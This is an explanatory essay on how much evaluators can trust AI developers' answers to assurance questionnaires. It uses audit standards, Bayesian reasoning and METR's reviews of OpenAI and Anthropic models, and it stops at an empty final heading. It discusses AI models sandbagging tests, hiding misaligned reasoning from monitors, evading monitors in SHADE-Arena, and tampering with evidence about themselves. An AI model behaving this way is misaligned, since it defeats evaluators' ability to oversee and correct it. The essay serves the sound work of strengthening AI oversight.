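# Probing questions put to AI developers: how much assurance do they give?

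## What are developers asked, and what would count as assurance?

Probing questions are prepared questions that an outsider puts to an organisation to expose weaknesses in its claims. Evaluators, regulators and business customers put them to AI companies because much of the information relevant to an AI system's safety is not public, including how the company trained the model, what its staff saw go wrong and who approved the release. Financial auditors have long used this method, but it is new in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, put its first "assurance checklist" to OpenAI in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) updated answers to a later questionnaire for the evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

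One question on these lists is whether the developer trained the model in any way that would hide a capability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) presents this as an assumption for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to confirm or deny. The assumption is that nobody trained or altered the model to lower, without any visible sign, a capability related to autonomous action or AI research, or in a way that would predictably have that effect. The evaluator asks because a test measures what a model does, so a model that had learned to do badly at research engineering would get a low score that would look like evidence of safety.

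If a company answers only "no, we did nothing of the kind", the evaluator does not know who answered or whether that person works on training or in the legal department. Nor does the evaluator know whether the respondent asked every team that touched the model or answered from memory. The "no" may cover all versions of the model or just the one on sale. It may also leave out side effects. A company can remove a subject from the training data for good reasons and lower the test scores without ever thinking of this as hiding anything. METR's wording covers side effects that a developer could have predicted. METR also asked for a brief explanation with each answer, which reduces some of this uncertainty.

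Assurance here means justified confidence that a stated claim about a system or an organisation is true. An evaluator who believes a true answer without good reason does not have assurance. An assurance checklist is a list of assumptions that an evaluator relies on and the developer confirms or denies, with reasons. An artifact is a record that people made during their work, such as a log, a configuration file or the minutes of a meeting, and that an evaluator can compare with an answer. The definition of "developer" used here comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies: a company that trains advanced models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. This excludes companies that only build products on another company's model.

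Questions to developers serve three purposes, and a single list often mixes them. Some seek a description, such as how the company monitors its models for misuse. Some seek a commitment, such as whether the company will tell the evaluator before it gives the model new tools. No record can yet confirm an answer of this second kind, because it concerns the future. Other questions test a claim that could be false by requesting evidence that would show it to be true. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Chapter 1* (2025), an optional checklist on emergency planning at military sites, consists almost entirely of such questions. Its items begin "Is there evidence that", and one of them concerns whether the site has exercised its emergency plan at least once a year. An assessor writes down observations and rates the site against each policy statement. To satisfy the item on exercises, somebody has to produce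 the record of an exercise, however well the plan is described. Readers of AI questionnaires go wrong when they mistake a description for a test, because a fluent account of a release process shows only that someone at the company can describe one.

### Three practices behind the method

In a financial audit, the auditor questions the company's managers and staff, through anything from formal written inquiries to informal conversation. Management also signs written representations, which are statements confirming what it has told the auditor. According to an archived standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, these representations document what managers have said, explicitly or by implication, and make misunderstandings less likely. The auditor considers the answers and representations along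 with the other evidence, then gives an opinion on the accounts.

Safety case review starts from a document that the developer writes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. It has to state its objective, its arguments, its evidence and the conditions under which it holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, a developer would argue that a model anyone can use with a free account has a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. A reviewer inside or outside the company looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument or its supporting evidence might be wrong. The case then goes to the decision-maker, such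 as the board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues insist that a list of good practices is not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why those practices together make the risk acceptable. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

The red-team interview borrows from security testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a system to show its owner how it fails. The questioner acts as an opponent and looks for flaws in the developer's claims. The engineers and managers who did the work answer live, without knowing the follow-up questions in advance. The questioner compares their answers with the company's written answers and with artifacts, and pursues any mismatch. METR asked Anthropic for a milder version, structured interviews with planned questions, with employees who had not seen the company's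 checklist answers. It had interviewed one employee by the time it published.

A checklist for an AI developer usually borrows its format from audits, its subject matter from safety cases and, at best, some of its follow-up from interviews. It does not automatically include the safeguards that apply to questions in those settings. Financial auditors, who have questioned companies the longest, have written their safeguards down.

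### Why auditors give little weight to inquiry alone

Under the current US standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, asking company personnel does not "by itself" give an auditor enough evidence to conclude that a control is effective. A control is a step that a company builds into its work to prevent or catch errors, such as a second person's approval. The international standard on written representations, which New Zealand has adopted as the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, requires auditors to obtain signed statements but treats them as insufficient evidence on their own for any of the matters they cover.

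The rule grew out of experience. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, a staff paper of the international board that writes these standards, the board began to revise the standard in 2004 partly because it was concerned that auditors relied too heavily on written representations. The problem persists, and the US securities regulator, the SEC, lists "only performing inquiries" among the shortcomings in auditors' responses to fraud risk in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*.

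Under *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources only, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A manager's answer about the company's own conduct is weak on both counts. Asking the same policy team more questions does not fix this, because under the same standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

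The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, advises that a sign-off on a review gives little or no evidence by itself that the review works. The auditor has to look at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate anything unusual. Similarly, a signed record that a safety committee approved an AI model's release shows that the committee approved it, but not whether anyone on the committee read the test results or sent anything back.

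Auditors therefore combine inquiry with other procedures. They inspect records, and they independently repeat procedures that the company's staff performed, which the PCAOB calls reperformance. For the question about hidden capabilities, they would read training logs and rerun the company's own evaluations. When auditors use information that the company produced, they also have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it.

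Confirming an answer independently is harder in AI than in accounting. An auditor who doubts a cash balance can write to the bank, but few people outside a developer have any record of how it trained a model, and sometimes the developer has little record either. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a fast-moving industry in which many regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and poor logging hinders audits. Where nobody kept a record, an evaluator may have only the developer's answer to go on, and the lack of other evidence doesn't make that answer any stronger.

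### Levels of assurance

Auditors also distinguish between levels of assurance. In a US financial audit, they aim for *reasonable assurance*, which means gathering enough evidence to reduce the risk of giving a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. This is a high standard, though short of certainty. A lighter review, based mostly on inquiries and analysis of the figures, gives *limited assurance*. The reviewer concludes only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. Under *AS 1105*, inquiry alone cannot reduce risk to an appropriately low level, so no number of answers can support reasonable assurance without other evidence.

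In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of this kind for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They equate the second level with reasonable assurance and model the fourth and highest on the verification of arms control treaties.

| Level | Duration | Weight on the company's statements | Interviews and internal records | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Heavy: written representations and attestations about training | Key staff, on governance and reporting lines; a few non-public documents on the audited system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training; any intentional concealment |
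| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Statements guide the work; conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Staff in safety, security, policy and product; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Slight: the auditor verifies every material part of the safety case | Anyone relevant; any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
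| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | None: the auditor allows for active deception | Short-notice interviews and unannounced inspections by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

Auditors check for hidden capabilities differently at each level. At AAL-1 the auditor tests the model with private evaluations but relies on an attestation about its training, which it largely accepts without checking. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured it that the relevant capabilities had not been artificially suppressed. METR published a summary of this and other assurances, with a warning that it had not independently verified them and was assuming them to be true. At AAL-2 an auditor would read samples of the training logs, reproduce some of the company's evaluations and use partial access to the model's internal workings to look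 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. AAL-3 adds automated detection of training that the company did not disclose. At AAL-4 the auditor no longer has to trust that the logs are genuine, because any tampering would leave a trace.

Written representations are therefore enough only at AAL-1, and only for modest conclusions. The sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level is worded negatively, as in limited assurance: in three weeks of testing, the auditor "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Their sample for AAL-2 is a positive finding that the auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company had followed its own release procedure. They acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum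 for frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is part of the reason. Their estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement and $1 million or more for AAL-2. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible when they wrote.

The scale is a proposal, with steps drawn from precedents in other industries. The last column is the most useful part for anyone reading a developer's answers. At both AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor may well catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud, so a customer who hears that a model "passed an audit" needs to know at which level.

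### How an answer can fail

Sometimes the respondent does not know the answer. In its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated to METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on its model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic intended to mislead. Knowledge of how a company trained a model is spread across many teams, and whoever fills in the form has only part of it. Follow-up questions work well against this kind of failure because an honest respondent also wants to find the correct answer.

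A respondent may also know the truth and misreport it, either by lying or by choosing vague words, such as "negligible", "substantial" or "no known reason", that leave the company room to decide what counts. More detail from the same person does not help much. The evaluator needs sources that the respondent does not control, which AAL-1 mostly lacks.

Finally, a developer can truthfully answer a question that misses what matters. An auditor who relies on that answer may make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is to examine a part and treat it as enough to judge the whole. For example, a company may truthfully report that it suppressed nothing in its flagship model when nobody has asked about a riskier research version it runs internally. Or an answer that was true of the system in June may not cover the same system in July, after the company has connected the model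 to a new tool. METR tried to guard against such gaps with a catch-all item, which asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of nothing else about the model that researchers would consider essential to judging its dangerous capabilities. However, such an item leaves the respondent to decide what is essential.

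## When is an answer evidence?

An answer supports a claim only if the evaluator would have been less likely to get that answer had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the answer if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the answer has no bearing on the claim, however sincere the respondent is.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the resulting change in the evaluator's confidence. Its simplest version uses odds, in which 90% confidence is 9 to 1:

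*odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio*

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a developer did not train its model to hide a capability, and asks the developer to confirm this. If the claim is true, the developer answers "yes" with probability 0.98, since even an honest company sometimes hedges or declines. If the claim is false, the developer still answers "yes" with probability 0.90, because the respondent may not know or may lie. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the odds from 9 to 9.8 and the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 90.7%.

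Suppose 1,000 developers are in this position. The claim is true for 900 of them, and 882 of those say "yes". It is false for the other 100, and 90 of those also say "yes". In total, 972 developers say "yes", and the claim is true for 882 of them.

Now suppose the evaluator asks for training logs and configuration files that support the claim, and that a developer with a false claim could supply convincing ones only 20% of the time. Then 20 of the 100 developers with false claims satisfy the evaluator. Of the 902 developers who satisfy the evaluator in total, 882 (97.8%) are telling the truth. The chance that the claim is false is now 2.2%, compared with 9.3% after a bare "yes".

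| What the evaluator asks for | Developer satisfies the request if the claim is true | Developer satisfies the request if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if satisfied | Confidence if not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "yes" | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 90.7% | 64.3% |
| An artifact, where companies keep good records | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 97.8% | 18.4% |
| An artifact, where record-keeping is patchy | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 96.4% | 81.8% |

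A developer that cannot produce good records loses most of the evaluator's confidence if honest companies normally keep them. The same failure is much weaker evidence of dishonesty when documentation is patchy, as Verma and colleagues describe, because many honest companies would fail too.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 20%. That figure holds only if the artifact is hard to fabricate and relevant to the claim. A developer making a false claim could write a policy document in an afternoon and supply it almost as easily as a "yes", so the ratio would fall back towards 1. Checking even a random sample of artifacts against the original systems makes fabrication riskier.

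### Measuring the weight of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, apply similar reasoning to safety arguments in general. Both work on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft software, and Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging such arguments. They point out that high confidence after seeing evidence may be mostly confidence that the assessor already had. In the example above, the evaluator held 90 of the 90.7 percentage points before asking anything. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which score how strongly evidence supports a claim, separately from how probable the claim is. Four of these measures, applied to the example with base-10 logarithms, give the following scores:

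| Measure | How to calculate it | Bare "yes" | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | Log of (confidence after ÷ confidence before) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Eells | Confidence after − confidence before | 0.007 | 0.078 |
| Good | Log of the likelihood ratio | 0.037 | 0.690 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | (p − q) ÷ (p + q), where p and q are the probabilities of the answer if the claim is true and if it is false | 0.043 | 0.661 |

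Good's measure, which came out of codebreaking in the Second World War, is the most useful one for questionnaires because calculating it requires estimating how likely the same answer would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby value the measure because this step makes assessors consider a contrary point of view. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they recommend using confirmation theory, defeaters and explicit counter-cases to protect against confirmation bias.

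They also separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Their example is the American bombers of the Second World War that came home with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engine (1.11). Armouring the fuselage for that reason would have been a mistake, because the data covered only the planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that armour should go where there were fewer holes, since planes hit there were less likely to return. An evaluator who takes "we know of no incidents" to mean that none happened makes the same kind of mistake, because the answer covers only what reached the respondent. A company with poor incident reporting may be more likely to give this answer than a careful one, in which case the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the answer counts slightly against the company.

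The measures can rank the same two pieces of evidence differently. Keynes's measure gives a higher score to evidence that lifts confidence from 10% to 20% than to evidence that lifts it from 90% to 97.8%, and Good's measure does the reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any score a rigid pass mark. They expect assessors to use the ideas informally, with numbers for "what if" experiments.

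A high score also does not make a claim probable. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the measures to judge whether evidence discriminates between true and false claims, and the posterior probability to measure confidence in the claim itself. Their earlier report illustrates the difference with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a positive result to 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 10% chance of having it, yet people in experiments answered 85% on average. Similarly, an evaluator who started with 10% confidence in the claim would reach only 35% after seeing the artifact in the worked example.

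The method's inputs are still subjective judgements, and few people have tried it on AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse but does not settle whether the resulting probabilities are worth the effort. Rushby also notes an external review that used the method on a Google DeepMind safety case.

### Thirty answers from one team

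Suppose a questionnaire has thirty questions that all bear on the same claim, and each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.09. If the answers were independent, the evaluator could multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of about 12.9. Confidence would reach 99.1%, so thirty weak answers would together outweigh one good artifact.

Now suppose that one policy team drafted all thirty answers from the same internal summary. If the summary is wrong, all the answers are wrong. Once the evaluator has read one "yes", they can predict the other twenty-nine whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratios of those twenty-nine are therefore close to 1, so confidence stays near 90.7%.

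Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule. If C is the claim, and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

*P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)*

The left side is the extra boost that the second piece of evidence gives the claim. The boost is largest when the second piece would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After a series of successful software tests, another success is unsurprising either way, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code itself.

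Two sources usually overlap in part, and the evaluator doesn't know by how much. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider two lines of support that each justify 49% confidence. The combined figure is 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely, and 98% if they cover entirely separate doubts. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. But an assessor who is only 90% sure that they are different enough ends up at 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. When independence is in doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby's conservative fallback is to take the confidence from the stronger source and add nothing for the other.

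An evaluator who wants to count answers as separate pieces of evidence needs to know who wrote each one and which records they used. This is a good reason to interview employees who have not seen the company's written answers, as METR asked to do at Anthropic.

### What a costless statement can convey

Economists have a theory of why the figure for false claims could be as high as 90%. They call statements "cheap talk" when they are free to make and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who gives a signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies.

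For example, suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator wants to assign a rating equal to the true score, and the developer wants a rating 0.1 higher. If the evaluator took exact figures at face value, a developer whose model scored 0.5 would report 0.6. The evaluator would expect this and discount the report, so exact figures would not be informative. Two vaguer messages can be. The developer says "low" when the score is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the evaluator assigns the average of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a true score of exactly 0.3, the developer wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower rating and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to misreport. If the developer wanted a rating at least 0.25 above the true score, no message would tell the evaluator anything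 about the score.

Crawford and Sobel also show that communication is more informative, in a precise sense, when the two sides' preferences are closer. An evaluator can reasonably give more weight to a developer's unsupported claims about protecting its models from theft than to its claims about whether a launch should wait, because the developer already wants to prevent theft.

The theory applies in full only if lying carries no penalty. AI companies face some legal and reputational risk if they make false statements, so they are closer to the case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where a sender can lie but is penalized for it. How much closer depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered.

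### When silence is bad news

A developer's answer is much better evidence if the evaluator can check it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by revealing the exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result, in which buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

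On this reasoning an evaluator could treat every blank on a questionnaire as a confession. Several things would have to hold, and with AI developers they often don't:

- **The developer has the information, and the evaluator knows it.** Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows that a sender who might have nothing to disclose can hide bad news by passing for someone who does not know. A developer with poor logs has this cover. Asking first whether a record exists takes some of it away.
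- **Disclosure costs nothing.** The teaching slides *Disclosure models* (2025) point out that if disclosure is costly, silence may only mean that the news was not good enough to cover the cost. Training details are often trade secrets, so a developer with good news may still keep them back.
- **The developer knows what the evaluator wants to hear.** Bond and Zeng (2018) look at silence when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A long list of past incidents might strike one evaluator as carelessness and another as good monitoring. They also cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, so silence does not always come from the worst.
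- **The evaluator is sceptical enough.** In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders withheld unfavourable information and that many receivers were too trusting about it unless they got repeated feedback. Evaluators of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because the truth about a training run may never come out.

A blank is still evidence, but how much depends on how many honest developers would have left it too.

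### What happens to the work nobody asks about

Questions can change what the developer does as well as what the evaluator believes. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study workers who have several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. They mostly assume that the burden on a worker depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so stronger rewards for one task draw attention away from the others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage is sometimes the best contract. The reward for a measurable task should be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure.

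A questionnaire on incident response might ask whether the company has a written procedure, a named owner and an annual exercise. Asking whether engineers feel free to report a near miss is harder. If a contract or a licence depends on the answers, the company has reason to shift effort towards the procedure. This does harm only if the answers bring real rewards and the extra effort comes out of other safety work. A company that hires more people to meet the request may lose nothing, and some of the work evaluators ask about, such as keeping logs, makes other safety work easier.

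Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give measurable tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could do this by setting up a compliance team to answer questionnaires, leaving its safety engineers free to work. But an evaluator could not count the team's thirty answers as separate pieces of evidence, because they would all come from one source, and the team would have less direct knowledge of the facts than the engineers.

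### Why ask anyway?

Even a weak answer creates a record, which becomes useful if the answer is specific enough for later evidence to contradict it, and if somebody keeps it and eventually compares it with that evidence. Grossman's example of a useless statement is a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" has no clear meaning. "We take hidden capabilities seriously" is too vague in the same way. "No training run for this model between January and June penalised success on research tasks" is specific enough that a leaked log could disprove it years later.

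Questions can also make someone responsible for the answer, if a named person with authority over the work signs it and a false answer has consequences. If a false "yes" has a 5% chance of coming to light, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain for lying to be a net loss on average. In the worked example, if such a penalty halved the share of false claims that get a "yes", from 90% to 45%, confidence would rise to 95.1% without any artifact.

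Grossman shows how taking responsibility for failure can fully replace verification. A seller who cannot prove a product's quality can offer a warranty against breakdown, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss gives better evidence of a strong case than one who gives a long account of past trials. In his model, though, the failure has to be easy to observe and the buyer's behaviour cannot affect it. The seller also has to be able to pay. AI developers could meet these conditions for ordinary service failures, but hardly for a catastrophe that exceeds the company's assets or for misuse that depends on what customers do.

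Finally, somebody has to look for the answer, as Anthropic did when METR followed up on Anthropic's answer about chain of thought. Searching helps when the respondent does not already know the answer, has access to the people and records needed to find it, and is willing to report bad news. The developer may then fix a problem it had missed, even if the evaluator learns very little from the final "yes".

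## What happened when evaluators put checklists to AI companies?

METR first used an assurance checklist in the summer of 2025, when it evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models soon to follow, could escape human control with catastrophic results. METR tested the model's capabilities and had another AI system read its written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Both methods depended on facts about training that only OpenAI knew. For example, if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep such signs out of its reasoning, the automated reader would have found nothing even if the model was underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents the checklist and the automated reading together as advances in method. METR did not quantify how much OpenAI's answers had raised its confidence, and it expected extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

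### Ten assumptions about Claude Opus 4

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very low "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report's three main claims about Opus 4 were that it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on.

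Three of them concern whether training could have made the model look weaker or safer than it was. One is the assumption that no training had silently reduced a relevant capability. For the second, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model pretend to be less capable or reason about how to do badly on a test. This covered every stage of training, because later training can teach a model to stop showing a habit without removing it. For the third, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the company knew of no reason why this model's test results would be more misleading than those of language models in general. Anthropic's first claim relied on the mistakes Opus 4 made on long tasks, so it would fail if the model had made them on purpose.

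A model can also be more capable when the company uses it than when an evaluator tests it. METR therefore included the assumption that Opus 4 had no surprising features unknown to METR, such as the ability to learn while in use or a notepad shared by many copies of the model. Copies with a shared notepad could coordinate, and an evaluator who tested one copy at a time would miss this. METR also included the assumption that no capability appeared only with tools, settings or prompting methods that Anthropic had not disclosed. The catch-all item about other essential information served the same purpose.

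Two assumptions concern the chain of thought, and Anthropic's second claim depended heavily on them. One was that the model did not do especially large amounts of computation between one visible token (a word or piece of a word) and the next. If it did, it might plan a deception without writing any of it down. The other was that Anthropic knew of no reason for the written reasoning to look more readable, honest or innocent than it was. METR broke this down into four narrower statements:

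- The reasoning came from pretraining and from reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes, and nobody had summarised or altered it.
- Nobody had trained it directly to be readable or to win human approval.
- The model had received no direct penalty for writing about scheming, deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour.
- Nobody had observed it to be less legible or less faithful than the reasoning of other language models.

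The statement about penalties matters most for sabotage, because such penalties can teach a model to hide bad intentions.

The last two assumptions concern METR's access. METR needed enough access and information to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally, and only Anthropic could judge whether it had done so. METR also needed to see the raw reasoning, since a summary might leave out a crucial sentence.

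Six of the ten assumptions concern, wholly or partly, what Anthropic knew or had observed. A company that never looked could truthfully confirm most of them. METR addressed this only for deliberate underperformance, by also requiring Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour. The same requirement would have strengthened several other assumptions.

### How METR tried to check the answers

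METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. An employee who knew an answer was false could then object, which makes a false answer riskier for the company even if no outsider sees it. For the interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, Anthropic asked on its internal chat for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact these volunteers and other staff privately. METR held one interview before publishing its review on October 28 and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the employee's beliefs and the company's answers. This is mildly reassuring, but one person can vouch for only part of the training process.

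METR could not publish the answers and did not reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. So outsiders have to rely on METR's reading of the answers, except on one point, where the first answer turned out to be wrong.

### The corrected answer

After reading the answers and the unredacted draft, METR asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, training pressure on the chain of thought, and whistleblowing. Anthropic had first said that the amount of training pressure was negligible, but METR's request led it to correct that answer and revise its report.

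Anthropic (2025) explained the error in the revised text. Some pressure during training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and "internal miscommunications" about this became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, but it had moved away from it in the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on their reasoning in future assessments. It said that working with METR had sped up some of these changes.

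The correction weakened Anthropic's argument but did not change METR's conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive everywhere without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that the model might naturally keep such reasoning unwritten, or might have learned to in training, especially if there had been pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. METR listed this as a significant disagreement that slightly reduced its confidence. It still agreed that catastrophic risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. An evaluator could not rely on limited capabilities when assessing a more capable model.

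Anthropic corrected what was apparently an honest mistake after a single request for detail, but the correction depended on the company searching its own records and reporting a result that hurt its case. A company that knew about the pressure and wanted to hide it could have answered the same request with a plausible explanation, and METR had no independent view of the training process to contradict it. The case therefore cannot be used to estimate how often METR would catch concealment. One correction in five requests is not an error rate either, because METR chose the areas it thought most important to its assessment.

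Other answers remained unverified. Anthropic gave METR estimates of "effective compute", which express a model's gains as the computing power they would have required with a fixed set of methods. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in capability between earlier models and Opus 4. Anthropic later added details of how it had made the estimates, but METR could not directly verify their accuracy. On whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance with its safety policy. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, which would make it more convincing when the company says it has found none.

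### The problem returned

Anthropic moved away from putting training pressure on the chain of thought, but did not maintain this in its later models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a critical post that draws on the company's own disclosures, describes two technical errors that exposed models' reasoning to the system that graded them. One affected a very small number of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other, which went unnoticed for a long time, affected about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

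How much harm this did is uncertain. One commenter argued that the affected tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, had checkable results, so the model's reasoning should not have affected its grade. Another replied that a grader might well mark down a model for saying it intended to cheat. In either case, company staff could have sincerely given a wrong answer about their practices, because they would have described what they meant the software to do rather than what it did.

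Looking at the data would have worked better than asking questions. The post suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, this check would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

### A faster round with OpenAI

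METR used the checklist again in November 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It sent the questions on November 5 and received answers to the most critical parts on November 10. It then had four days to follow up on the answers before sharing a preliminary report with OpenAI on November 14.

The published summary includes assurances about the company as well as the model. OpenAI told METR that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. These assurances mattered because a model in either position might tamper with evidence about itself.

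METR could compare one assurance with its own results. OpenAI said that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with the growth in training compute. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, up from 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fitted the long-term trend. METR also found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. But the value of that search depended partly on another of OpenAI's answers, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR described its evidence on this point as weak.

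### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR softened or dropped several objections after Anthropic replied, and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised the report.

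Anthropic had reported strong results for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In one reply, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR (2026) agreed overall that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

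A separate dispute concerned whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### What sixteen employees were able to answer

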